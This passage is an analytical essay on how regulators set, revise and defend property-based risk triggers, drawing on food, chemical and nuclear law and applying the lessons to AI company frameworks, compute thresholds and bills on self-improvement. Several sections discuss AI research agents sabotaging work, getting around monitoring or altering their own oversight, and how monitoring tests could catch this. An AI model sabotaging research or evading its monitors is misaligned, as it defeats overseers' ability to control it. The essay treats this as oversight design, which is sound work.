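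Red No. 3, a colouring used in sweets and cherries, also caused tumours by a route that does not apply to people. High doses raise the level of a hormone that makes the thyroid grow, and Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Red No. 3 Authorizations to be Revoked* (2025) explains that rats are much more sensitive to this than humans are. The FDA (2025) agreed that the mechanism "does not occur in humans" but still withdrew its approval in January 2025 "as a matter of law". Food companies have until January 2027 to remove the dye, and drug makers have until January 2028.

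The FDA had little choice but to ban Red No. 3 in food once campaigners forced it to decide. In the 1980s it had tried to exempt two dyes whose lifetime cancer risks it put at no more than one in 9 million and one in 19 billion, but an appeals court ruled in 1987 that the clause allowed no exception, however small the risk. The FDA banned Red No. 3 in cosmetics in 1990 but allowed it in food for another 35 years. Campaign groups including the Center for Science in the Public Interest relied on the cosmetics ban in their 2022 petition, according to DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3* (2025).

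The evidence about mechanism was similar in both cases, but saccharin had millions of loyal customers, so Congress intervened to keep it on the market. A product's popularity is a poor reason to exempt it. A defender of the clause could answer that a rigid rule is hard to lobby against, that companies can always find an expert who doubts that the rat tumours matter for people, and that nobody needs cherries to be dyed red. These are fair reasons to make exemptions difficult, but not to rule them out. The law could have let the FDA approve an additive if the manufacturer showed that the mechanism does not apply to people.

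### Building revision into a law

Governments have several legal devices for changing a rule without waiting for a crisis. One of the most precise is Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. The agreement normally requires countries to base their health and safety measures on a scientific risk assessment. Article 5.7 lets a country act "provisionally" when the evidence is insufficient, but the country must look for the missing information and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

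Japan lost a WTO case on this point in 1999. It had required exporters to test their pest treatments separately on each variety of fruit. The appeal judges found that Japan had not looked for evidence that varieties differed, although such evidence would have been fairly easy to get, and that four years was too long to go without a review. In a later case about apples, they held that a country can't use Article 5.7 when there is already enough evidence to assess the risk, even if scientists remain unsure. Article 5.7 does not cover AI, but an AI law could also require the regulator to look for the missing evidence and review its rule within a reasonable time.

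A sunset clause makes an approval or a restriction expire on a fixed date unless officials renew it. EU approvals of new pesticide ingredients last at most ten years, after which the manufacturer has to return with up-to-date evidence. If a restriction expires instead, companies gain from any delay in the research, and the hazard may go unregulated because nobody studied it. This is a good reason to prefer the approach the European Commission set out in 2000, which ties a restriction's duration to the science rather than to a date.

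Legislators can also delegate part of a rule, usually a number or a list, to an agency. The agency can't change the rule's purpose, but it can change the delegated part in months, whereas a new law may take years.

These devices do not ensure that anyone produces the evidence a review needs. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveyed US health, safety and environmental programmes and found five that both tried to revise their rules as knowledge improved and took steps to produce that knowledge. McCray, Oye and Petersen call this "planned adaptation" and consider it rare. The five include programmes on air pollution and aircraft safety. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must review its limits for common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. After a plane crash, one agency investigates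 and another decides whether to change the rules, so the investigators have no rules of their own to defend.

### How AI companies have rewritten their triggers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each began with a threshold for autonomy, and each later removed or weakened it while keeping one for AI R&D automation. They may have had good reasons, but a company that writes its own threshold, measures its own models and can change the threshold at any time has an even clearer conflict of interest than NIH had. It therefore matters whether a company changed a threshold because of new evidence or simply because a model was getting close to it.

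OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked four kinds of risk. One was "model autonomy", which covered a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help as well as its ability to do AI research. In April 2025 OpenAI kept only the AI research part as a tracked risk, under the name "AI self-improvement", and moved long-range autonomy and replication to its Research Categories. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the aim as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

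OpenAI's reasons for this change were that the danger of replication was poorly understood or hard to test, not that replication had been found safe. OpenAI probably wasn't responding to a model approaching the new threshold either, since it rated the first models it released under the new framework, o3 and o4-mini, below "High" in every category. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that a company can't "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". This is the usual argument for a property-based trigger, and it has force here because OpenAI removed the threshold before it knew more about the pathway.

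Google DeepMind (2024) also began with a separate category for autonomy. By September 2025, according to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, its staff were identifying the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm, then setting each threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. These thresholds have a clear rationale, but they can't cover a path that the staff failed to foresee.

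In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a second type of threshold, "tracked capability levels". One concerns stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its circumstances, such as whether anyone is watching it). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports the addition but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement. This revision warrants less suspicion because it gave the company more to do.

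Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model able to replicate and adapt without help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that required only further tests and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and it had come to think that replication at that level did not call for the stronger safeguards. Starting with a provisional threshold is sensible, but the changelog cites no experiment that justified relaxing this one.

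The same revision introduced a threshold for AI research, and the next big change came as models approached it. Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In the new version, it promises to delay development only in limited circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors.

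Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, and it is a reason to doubt that pausing alone would help, but it is not evidence that automated research is less dangerous than Anthropic had thought.

Later revisions made the threshold more exact. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that AI must double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. In July it specified that the doubling is measured against the fastest pace reached before AI contributed much to research. Suppose a benchmark index rose by 10 points a year in that period. Other sources of progress have since weakened, so the index would now rise by only 5 points a year without AI, but it rises by 10 with AI's help. Although AI has doubled the current pace, the index would have to rise by 20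 points a year to meet the threshold.

Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, whereas in this case progress would probably continue at a steady rate. The reasoning is sound, but the timing was awkward because METR thought the models of 15 July, a week after the change, might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures in the company's August risk report imply that progress had sped up 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

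The narrower wording did not keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. Including expectations is wise because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. But Zinner points out that outsiders can't check the forecasts because Anthropic has not published enough of them.

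Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expected companies to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. Anthropic had not done so by early December, when its policy page still listed the July version as current. But crossing the threshold now has much milder consequences than it would have had under the original policy. Anthropic plans to keep complete logs of its AI development, run ambitious security projects and test its models for bad behaviour, but the policy does not automatically require a pause.

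### Who can amend the AI laws?

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower its computation threshold of 10^25 operations, or add benchmarks, to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament or the member states can block a change within three months, and can extend that period by another three. The Commission had not changed the threshold by December 2026, despite the warning from the experts who drafted the code of practice.

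The two developments named in the Act can push the threshold in opposite directions. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware lets many more companies cross it, which creates pressure to raise it. The Act also targets models that match the most advanced ones, so the threshold can rise simply because those models have improved. This keeps the number of regulated companies manageable, but a model that could help with a cyberattack in 2025 does not become harmless because a better one exists. Before raising the threshold, the Commission should therefore have evidence that models just below the new level are safe enough without the extra duties.

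Companies that sign the code of practice must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are no longer adequate. Whenever they change a framework, they must record how and why. The yearly deadline prevents endless delay, and the second condition lets new evidence prompt an earlier review.

California's SB 53 likewise requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could still weaken a threshold just before a model crosses it, but would have to defend the change in public. The state's Department of Technology must also report every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model. The department can only recommend changes, so the figure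 of 10^26 operations will stay until the legislature amends the law.

None of these provisions requires the government to research whether the trigger is right. A law based on planned adaptation would also fund that research, such as experiments on how well monitoring catches sabotage, and would give the results to a body that neither builds AI nor wrote the original rule.

### Four ways to revise a trigger

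Officials who learn more about a hazard can narrow its trigger, widen it, replace it with a pathway-based rule, or repeal it. Suppose a law requires companies to monitor and test any AI agents that do most of their research. Different evidence would justify each change:

| Revision | Earlier example | Evidence that would justify it for AI research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | NIH exempted many DNA experiments in 1978 | Testers secretly add sabotage to routine work such as fixing bugs, and monitoring catches nearly all of it over several generations of models |
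| Widen | The EU began to accept evidence of build-up in mammals as well as fish | Agents that do only a small share of the research get around monitoring, or new tools make a weaker model as capable as the ones the law covers |
| Replace with a pathway-based rule | The EU classified some carbon tubes by the length and thickness that make them dangerous | Experiments show that serious harm requires a particular condition, such as agents being able to alter their own monitoring, and a search for other routes finds none |
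| Repeal | Congress dropped the warning on saccharin | Agents do nearly all research for several years without speeding it up further, and strong tests find no tendency to sabotage it |

The less likely a test is to detect a problem, the less a clean result should reduce concern. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a company's agents would sabotage its research, and the company runs a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test would detect such agents 90% of the time, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1%. If it would detect them only 20% of the time, perhaps because the agents can recognise the test, a clean result reduces the chance to about 8%. In the earlier product example, waiting was better whenever the chance of harm was above 7%, so a clean result from the weaker test would not change the decision to wait.

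Replacing a trigger needs more caution than narrowing it, because a rule based on the known pathway doesn't cover any undiscovered route to harm. The EU avoided this gap with nanotubes by keeping its broad definition of nanomaterials when it added the cancer classification. An AI regulator could similarly keep requiring reports from every company that automates its research, while limiting the expensive duties to the conditions that experiments have shown to be dangerous.

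## What keeps a property-based trigger from being arbitrary?

A company that has to test its coating because the half-life is 61 days, while a competitor's 59-day coating goes on sale untested, will probably call the rule arbitrary. It could mean any of three things:

- Nobody has given a good reason to connect the property with harm. A rule that applied only to blue coatings would have this fault.
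- The property matters, but the regulator could just as well have set the limit at 50 days or 70.
- The rule is too vague to apply evenly. If it covered coatings that "last too long", two inspectors could disagree about the same coat.

Evidence can show how a property leads to harm, and careful drafting can make a vague trigger precise. But no evidence will show that a limit should be 60 days rather than 61, so anyone defending the limit has to argue that some line is necessary and that this one is in a sensible place.

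### Antibiotics in animal feed

In two cases about farm antibiotics, European judges considered how much of a link to harm a regulator needs. Farmers had long added low doses of the drugs to feed to speed animals' growth. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's member states, banned four of them because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people, though nobody had proved that this was happening. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of the banned drugs, virginiamycin, sued to overturn the ban. So did Alpharma, which made another, bacitracin zinc.

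Pfizer had a good argument, because the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin was not an immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that even the Danish laboratory whose report supported the complaint accepted this, since Danish doctors were not yet using that class of antibiotics. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, with new evidence that resistance could spread. The committee replied only that the study contained no new information.

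The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld both bans in September 2002. Officials may act before a risk is fully apparent, but not on "mere conjecture", according to the court's press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (Court of First Instance, 2002) rules out a "purely hypothetical" approach to risk and requires scientific data that adequately support the concern. Officials may reject their scientific committee's advice only if they give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. The judges would intervene only if officials had made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion.

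The feed ban met this test because scientists had described the path from the farm to the hospital, and three studies supported the link. The raincoat coating might well fail it, because nobody suspects the coating of causing harm. However, the Court of First Instance also let officials consider how long the effects would last, whether they could be reversed and whether they might appear late. A European regulator can therefore act on less evidence of harm when a hazard has a property such as persistence, but probably still needs some.

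The scientific evidence was weaker in Alpharma's case, but the case is more useful for justifying property-based triggers. The scientific committee had never given an opinion on bacitracin zinc, yet the judges accepted a rule that kept the whole class of antibiotics also used in human medicine out of animal feed. Officials could extend what they knew about some members of the class to a drug nobody had examined, because resistance is harmful when doctors use the same drugs. Supporters of the PFAS restriction need a similar argument.

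### Lead and benzene

EPA faced a similar challenge in 1973, when it ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let it regulate additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Manufacturers argued that this wording required proof of actual harm. People also took in lead from food, water and old paint, so EPA could not show that exhaust fumes alone had poisoned anyone.

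In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit agreed with the manufacturers and overturned the rules as arbitrary. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rules by five votes to four in March 1976. The majority held that EPA could assess the risk and, if it was significant, act before the harm happened. A small chance of a grave harm could be enough. Because the law was precautionary and the science unsettled, it would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect".

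Later events supported the decision. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. In 1977 Congress relaxed the wording of the Act to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger health, a phrase that later caused much difficulty in pathogen research.

The Supreme Court was stricter in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Everyone agreed that high doses of benzene cause leukaemia. When a substance caused cancer and nobody could identify a safe dose, OSHA's policy was to set the limit at the lowest level industry could achieve and afford. The trigger was therefore a property of the substance,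 so the duty applied regardless of how much danger workers faced at the existing limit.

Four justices held that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk" at that limit, and a fifth voted with them for other reasons. The four said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing petrol vapour might well be. OSHA has to use its own judgement in the millionfold range between those two risks. The four also allowed it to make cautious assumptions where the science was uncertain.

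In 1987 OSHA reissued the same limit, this time with the risk estimates it had lacked. It estimated that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. Requiring a finding of significant risk made the rule much easier to defend, but it also delayed the rule by nine years. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposure above the new limit during that delay would eventually kill between 30 and 490 people.

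Both American cases concern agencies using powers that Congress gave them in general terms. Congress can attach a duty to a property alone, as it did with the Delaney Clause, so neither ruling would stop it from doing the same for AI. The rulings would matter more if Congress told a new agency to control "dangerous" models and left it to choose the trigger. That agency could also expect less deference from judges than EPA had. The D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret ambiguous laws for themselves.

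### Genetically modified crops

Precaution can also become arbitrary when officials keep citing uncertainty after scientists have assessed the risk. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO about European restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops. The EU had approved no new GM crops since 1999, and six member states, including France and Germany, had banned products that the EU had approved.

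The WTO panel in *EC–Biotech* (2006) found that the pause in approvals had caused undue delay. The EU defended the national bans under Article 5.7, which allows provisional measures when there is too little evidence to assess a risk. The panel found that there had been enough evidence for a risk assessment when each country acted, because the EU's own committees had assessed the products and had kept their conclusions after reviewing the countries' objections. Article 5.7 therefore didn't apply, and the bans broke the normal rule that such measures must rest on a risk assessment.

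The panel rejected the EU's argument that a more cautious society needs more evidence before it can call the evidence sufficient. It did not rule that GM crops were safe, or that governments must follow the majority of scientists. The six countries could have relied on a risk assessment by dissenting experts, but none of the documents they produced amounted to one.

This test is not too rigid, because evidence that was once sufficient can become insufficient again. In a 2008 dispute about hormones in beef, the WTO's appeal judges accepted that new studies can cast enough doubt on an old assessment to justify provisional measures. Evidence about AI could often become insufficient, because a new tool can make last year's evaluation of a model uninformative.

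### Who can say that 60 days is right?

Judges have been more relaxed about exact numbers. In a 1928 dissent that later judges have often quoted, Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if a line must be drawn and logic cannot fix it precisely, courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

Nuclear regulators set different risk limits, and no one thinks them irrational for it. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, operators in the United States must keep the estimated chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, while the French limit is 1 in 100,000. With 100 reactors exactly at the limit, the American figure implies about one such accident every century and the French figure about one every thousand years. Britain relies less on fixed numbers and asks operators to reduce risk until the cost of reducing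 it further would be disproportionate to the benefit.

All three countries can explain what their threshold is for, and a French engineer could say what the extra safety costs. Behrens and Özcan find that AI developers' commitments are usually less clear, because a "loosely defined" condition leads, at most, to a loosely defined response. A number is easiest to defend when it measures the harm itself, as these do. Otherwise, the regulator must also explain why what it measures is a good substitute for the harm.

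### Twenty genetic changes

The EU's plan for gene-edited plants depends on a substitute of this kind. Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds, and EU law exempts the resulting plants from its rules on GM organisms. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with newer editing tools are not exempt. In 2023 the European Commission proposed lifting most of the rules for gene-edited plants that could also have come from conventional breeding.

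Under the proposal, a plant qualifies for the lightly regulated group if it has no more than 20 genetic changes of certain kinds. One kind is inserting or replacing up to 20 letters of DNA, and another is deleting a stretch of any length. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025 that kept the two-category system, subject to formal approval by both. The deal excludes plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide from the lightly regulated group, however few changes they have.

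The French agency ANSES objected that the criteria lacked a clear scientific basis and did not reflect risk. EFSA replied in 2024 that the same kinds and numbers of changes already arise in plants naturally or through older breeding methods, so the potential risks are similar.

ANSES is right that the number of genetic changes is a poor measure of danger. Changing a single DNA letter can make a plant tolerate a herbicide. In 2018, Susana Sánchez-León and colleagues edited 35 genes in one line of wheat to reduce the proteins that harm people with coeliac disease. That wheat would exceed the limit, although nobody has suggested that the changes past the twentieth made it more dangerous.

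EFSA's reply is more convincing because it treats the limit of 20 changes as a measure of similarity to ordinary crops, not of harm. By that measure the limit is, if anything, strict, since a plant grown from chemically treated seed can have thousands of mutations. But a gene editor chooses which genes to change. Suppose random mutation disables any given gene in one plant in 1,000. Only about one plant in a billion would then have three particular genes disabled at once, although a breeder could also combine them over several generations of crossing. Twenty chosen changes may therefore produce a plant that breeders would never have made by chance, and counting the changes wouldn't show this.

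A reasonable defence is that the limit is a convenient way to sort plants, and that excluding herbicide-tolerant plants from lighter regulation deals directly with one known problem. It is harder to justify exempting a plant with 5,000 random mutations while regulating one with 21 deliberate changes. If 21 changes are enough to require an assessment, regulators need a better reason than farmers' familiarity with randomly mutated plants to exempt one with 5,000.

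### Training computation

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler carefully defend using training computation as a trigger for AI rules. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can generally do more damage. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will use before training begins, outsiders can partly verify the amount, and reducing it usually means accepting a weaker model. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use computation only as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, not which safeguards they need.

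Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computation and capability is too unstable even for this. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that performed worse than Llama 3 8B, a much smaller one from 2024. A common estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

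Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Falcon had 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10^24 training operations. Llama had 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 × 10^23 operations. A threshold between these two totals would have covered Falcon but missed Llama, the better model.

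Hooker suggests setting a threshold that moves with the field, such as one covering the top few per cent of recent models, and combining computation with other measures of risk. A moving threshold would stop the number of regulated models from growing without limit. But a company could not be sure when it began training whether its model would end up in the top group, and one of the main advantages of computation is that it is easy to predict.

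The experts who led the drafting of the European code warned that a threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models. They also suggested that the European Commission announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. That would be quick, but many companies would still be formally covered by a law that officials had promised not to enforce fully against them, and officials can change their minds. Raising the threshold or exempting particular models would be clearer. The experts also noticed that nobody at the EU's AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier, and proposed a team to do this. Without one, it is hard to see how the office would know when its threshold was no longer suitable.

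Heim and Koessler's position holds up against most of Hooker's criticism as long as the consequences of crossing the threshold are light. A filter that ranks some models in the wrong order can still be useful, but it can't justify a pause or a prison sentence.

### Vague words and heavy penalties

With a numerical threshold, a company can at least tell whether a rule applies to it. EU law requires rules to be clear and their application foreseeable, as the Court of First Instance repeated in Alpharma's case. In the United States, a criminal law can be unconstitutional if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits.

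*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is a useful warning for anyone drafting an AI law. A federal statute imposed a much longer sentence on people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which included any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply that clause, judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and guess whether it was risky enough. The Supreme Court tried several times to make sense of the clause before striking it down. It added that phrases like "substantial risk" are usually acceptable when judges apply them to what somebody actually did.

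The Sanders–Casar bill would ban AI with characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, so a court would also have to imagine events that have not happened. Reason points out that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A researcher could therefore face prison for misjudging a possibility that experts disagree about.

### When most flagged models are harmless

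Even a clear trigger with a well-supported link to harm will miss some dangerous cases and flag some harmless ones. Suppose companies have built 200 AI models, of which 10 are dangerous, and a trigger flags 9 of the dangerous models and 38 of the 190 harmless ones. This is quite a good trigger, because it flags 90% of the dangerous models and leaves 80% of the harmless ones alone. But only 9 of the 47 models it flags, or 19%, are dangerous.

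The trigger is still informative. A flagged model has a 19% chance of being dangerous, while a model that escapes the trigger has a chance of 1 in 153, or less than 1%. That is a good reason to test the 47 models. Now suppose the test identifies 8 of the 9 dangerous models and wrongly fails 2 of the 38 harmless ones. The regulator could then choose between these policies:

| Policy | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models lost |
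|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 190 |
| Test flagged models and ban those that fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 190 |
| Ban all flagged models | 9 of 10 | 38 of 190 |
| Ban everything | 10 of 10 | 190 of 190 |

Banning all 47 models stops one more dangerous model than testing does, but also stops 36 more harmless ones. A ban is therefore better than testing only if a dangerous model does more than 36 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. Without a test, a ban would be better than doing nothing if that ratio were more than about 4 (38 ÷ 9), so a workable test makes a ban much harder to justify.

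An error rate of 81% doesn't by itself settle whether a ban is justified, because a catastrophe may be far more than 36 times worse than losing a useful product. But the same reasoning would justify banning the other 153 models if the catastrophe were more than 152 times worse, because one of them is dangerous too. Defenders of a ban need some evidence about how likely a "dangerous" model is to cause the catastrophe, or they will end up forbidding everything, which was Sunstein's complaint about strong precaution.

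Real regulators don't know how many dangerous models exist. If only one of the 200 were dangerous and the trigger were equally accurate, about 2% of flagged models would be dangerous instead of 19%. To estimate how many dangerous models a trigger misses, someone has to test a sample of the models it doesn't flag, as the new American policy on pathogen research allows audits of projects that scientists have declared harmless. Testing a quarter of the 153 unflagged models would have only a one-in-four chance of including the dangerous one, so a reliable estimate would take years of audits.

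### Six tests

The rulings and the disputed lines suggest six questions to ask about any property-based trigger:

1. Has somebody stated how the property could cause harm or make it worse, with some evidence? The European judges required this of the feed ban.
2. Does the rule treat similar things alike? The exemption for plants with thousands of random mutations is hard to square with this.
3. Would two competent people who measured the property get the same answer?
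4. Is the duty mild enough for the number of harmless things it will cover?
5. Can someone challenge the result with evidence about a particular case?
6. Does the rule have a date for review, and will anyone collect the evidence that the review needs?

A trigger doesn't have to do perfectly on every question. A persistence limit does only moderately well on the third, about measurement, because half-lives are hard to measure precisely, but a company can rebut the result with a better study. If a trigger can't be measured reliably, the duty it imposes should at least be mild.

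### "Able to modify its own functions"

Self-modification is one of the six traits that would make an AI system illegal under the Sanders–Casar bill. The argument is that a system that can change itself might remove its own restrictions, or become more capable without anyone noticing.

The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that researchers still lack clear frameworks for thinking about where self-improvement would lead. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) challenges the usual assumption that an AI would improve itself if it could, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. An improved version might not share the original's goals, so the original could have the same reason as people to hold back. This is a fair objection to stories about an AI that improves itself in secret. It is less reassuring about companies,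 which Conitzer notes are starting to pursue self-improvement deliberately.

A worse problem is that the wording covers the wrong systems. A phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary modifies its own functions, and so does a programming agent that writes itself a tool for reading spreadsheets. But the phrase probably wouldn't cover a model that designed a far more powerful successor without changing itself.

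Part of the confusion comes from the term "self-improvement". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects many definitions. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a system that understands its own behaviour and changes itself to do better. Conitzer describes one that creates another, better system. A rule written for Omohundro's definition might not cover most of what AI companies are now trying to do.

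The trait is also difficult to measure, because it depends on what access people give the model. The same model may be able to modify itself only if it has permission to edit its own software, so evaluators who grant different permissions could get different results. A complete ban is about the worst duty to attach to a trigger broad enough to cover phone keyboards. The definition also leaves little room for a rebuttal, because having the trait is enough to meet it.

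Josh Hawley's U.S. Senate bill refers more narrowly to a capacity to modify or enhance a system's functions independently "in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". This excludes the keyboard and comes much closer to describing a pathway to harm. It is only one of three traits that a system must have, or easily acquire, to count as superintelligence. The others are working autonomously for long periods and matching people at most tasks. Training computation, rather than any of these traits, determines which companies must take part in the bill's testing programme, so a borderline case would matter less.

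The bill also does better on review. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and officials would have to update their recommendations every year based on the test results. The bill's computation threshold would be harder to change, because Congress would have to pass a resolution approving any new definition.

### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, has a much stronger link to harm, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare safeguards. The measure is uncertain, but the consequences of crossing the threshold are mild enough to allow for that, since they do not include an automatic pause.

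Measurement is the trigger's weak point. METR's estimates for the company varied so widely that two careful evaluators could easily disagree about whether its pace had doubled.

The threshold could also treat similar companies differently if other companies adopted it, because it compares each company with its own past. Suppose one company's models improved by 10 points a year on some index before AI helped much with research, and now improve by 20. A rival's models have gone from 16 points a year to 24. The first company has crossed the threshold and the rival hasn't, although the rival's models are improving faster and governments have less time to react to them. A law could address this by also applying the same duties at an absolute pace, such as 20 points a year.

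In chemical regulation, a company needs the right to challenge a result so it can show that its product is safe when the regulator thinks otherwise. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, so outsiders need a way to challenge a finding that it has not. METR could do this to some extent, and a regulator with confidential access could do it routinely. California's yearly reviews only partly meet the sixth test, because nobody has to fund the research they need.

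### Is there a better wording?

In August 2026 there were "no agreed-upon signals" for when AI self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The institute, an American research group, started an $875,000 project with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign organisation, to develop such signals. It expects self-improvement to come from many small advances in models, tools and the systems that connect them, rather than a single breakthrough. If so, a test of the model alone could miss advances in the tools and connecting systems.

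In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, project lead Krystal Jackson asks the more promising question of how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which "configurations" call for stronger safeguards. A configuration includes what people have connected to the model and what they allow it to do, so using the term avoids having to decide what a model is "able" to do in the abstract.

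A Chinese commentary goes further and proposes five levels, based on how much of the improvement process AI carries out. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) sets them out as follows:

| What the AI does | Proposed duty |
|---|---|
| Helps with ordinary research | None |
| Optimises towards a fixed goal | Run it in isolation and keep logs |
| Proposes its own hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limit its access to resources and require outside tests |
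| Carries out most of the research process | Special licence and continuous audits |
| Completes the whole loop | No unsupervised development, and the highest level of security for experiments |

The commentary uses "the whole loop" to mean a process in which AI finds a weakness, proposes a change and makes it, the result is independently evaluated, and people have less to do in each round. It also recommends that companies divide these steps so that no system both makes a change and evaluates it.

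The levels match duties to evidence better than either American bill does, and they would require a keyboard's maker to do no more than run it in isolation and keep logs. The boundaries of the levels are still vague, especially the phrase "most of the research process". An engineer who approves 500 changes in an afternoon is taking part in the process but may not be controlling it.

A narrower rule might apply when an AI system changes how a company trains, monitors or restricts a model, and the change takes effect before a person or a separately developed system has tested it. This rule would exempt the keyboard, because it doesn't alter the training or monitoring of an AI model in a company's research programme. It would cover a model that designs its successor, even if that model never changed itself. It might also cover an agent that made a training program 5% cheaper to run, but at first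 the company would only have to record the change and test it afterwards.

This wording still depends on what counts as a test, and a company could satisfy it with a reviewer who approves everything. An inspector could check for this by secretly planting faults in the changes under review. If the reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted faults in one quarter and only 6 of 20 in the next, they have probably stopped reading the changes. The regulator could then cite the measured drop as a reason to limit what the agents may do until the reviews improve.
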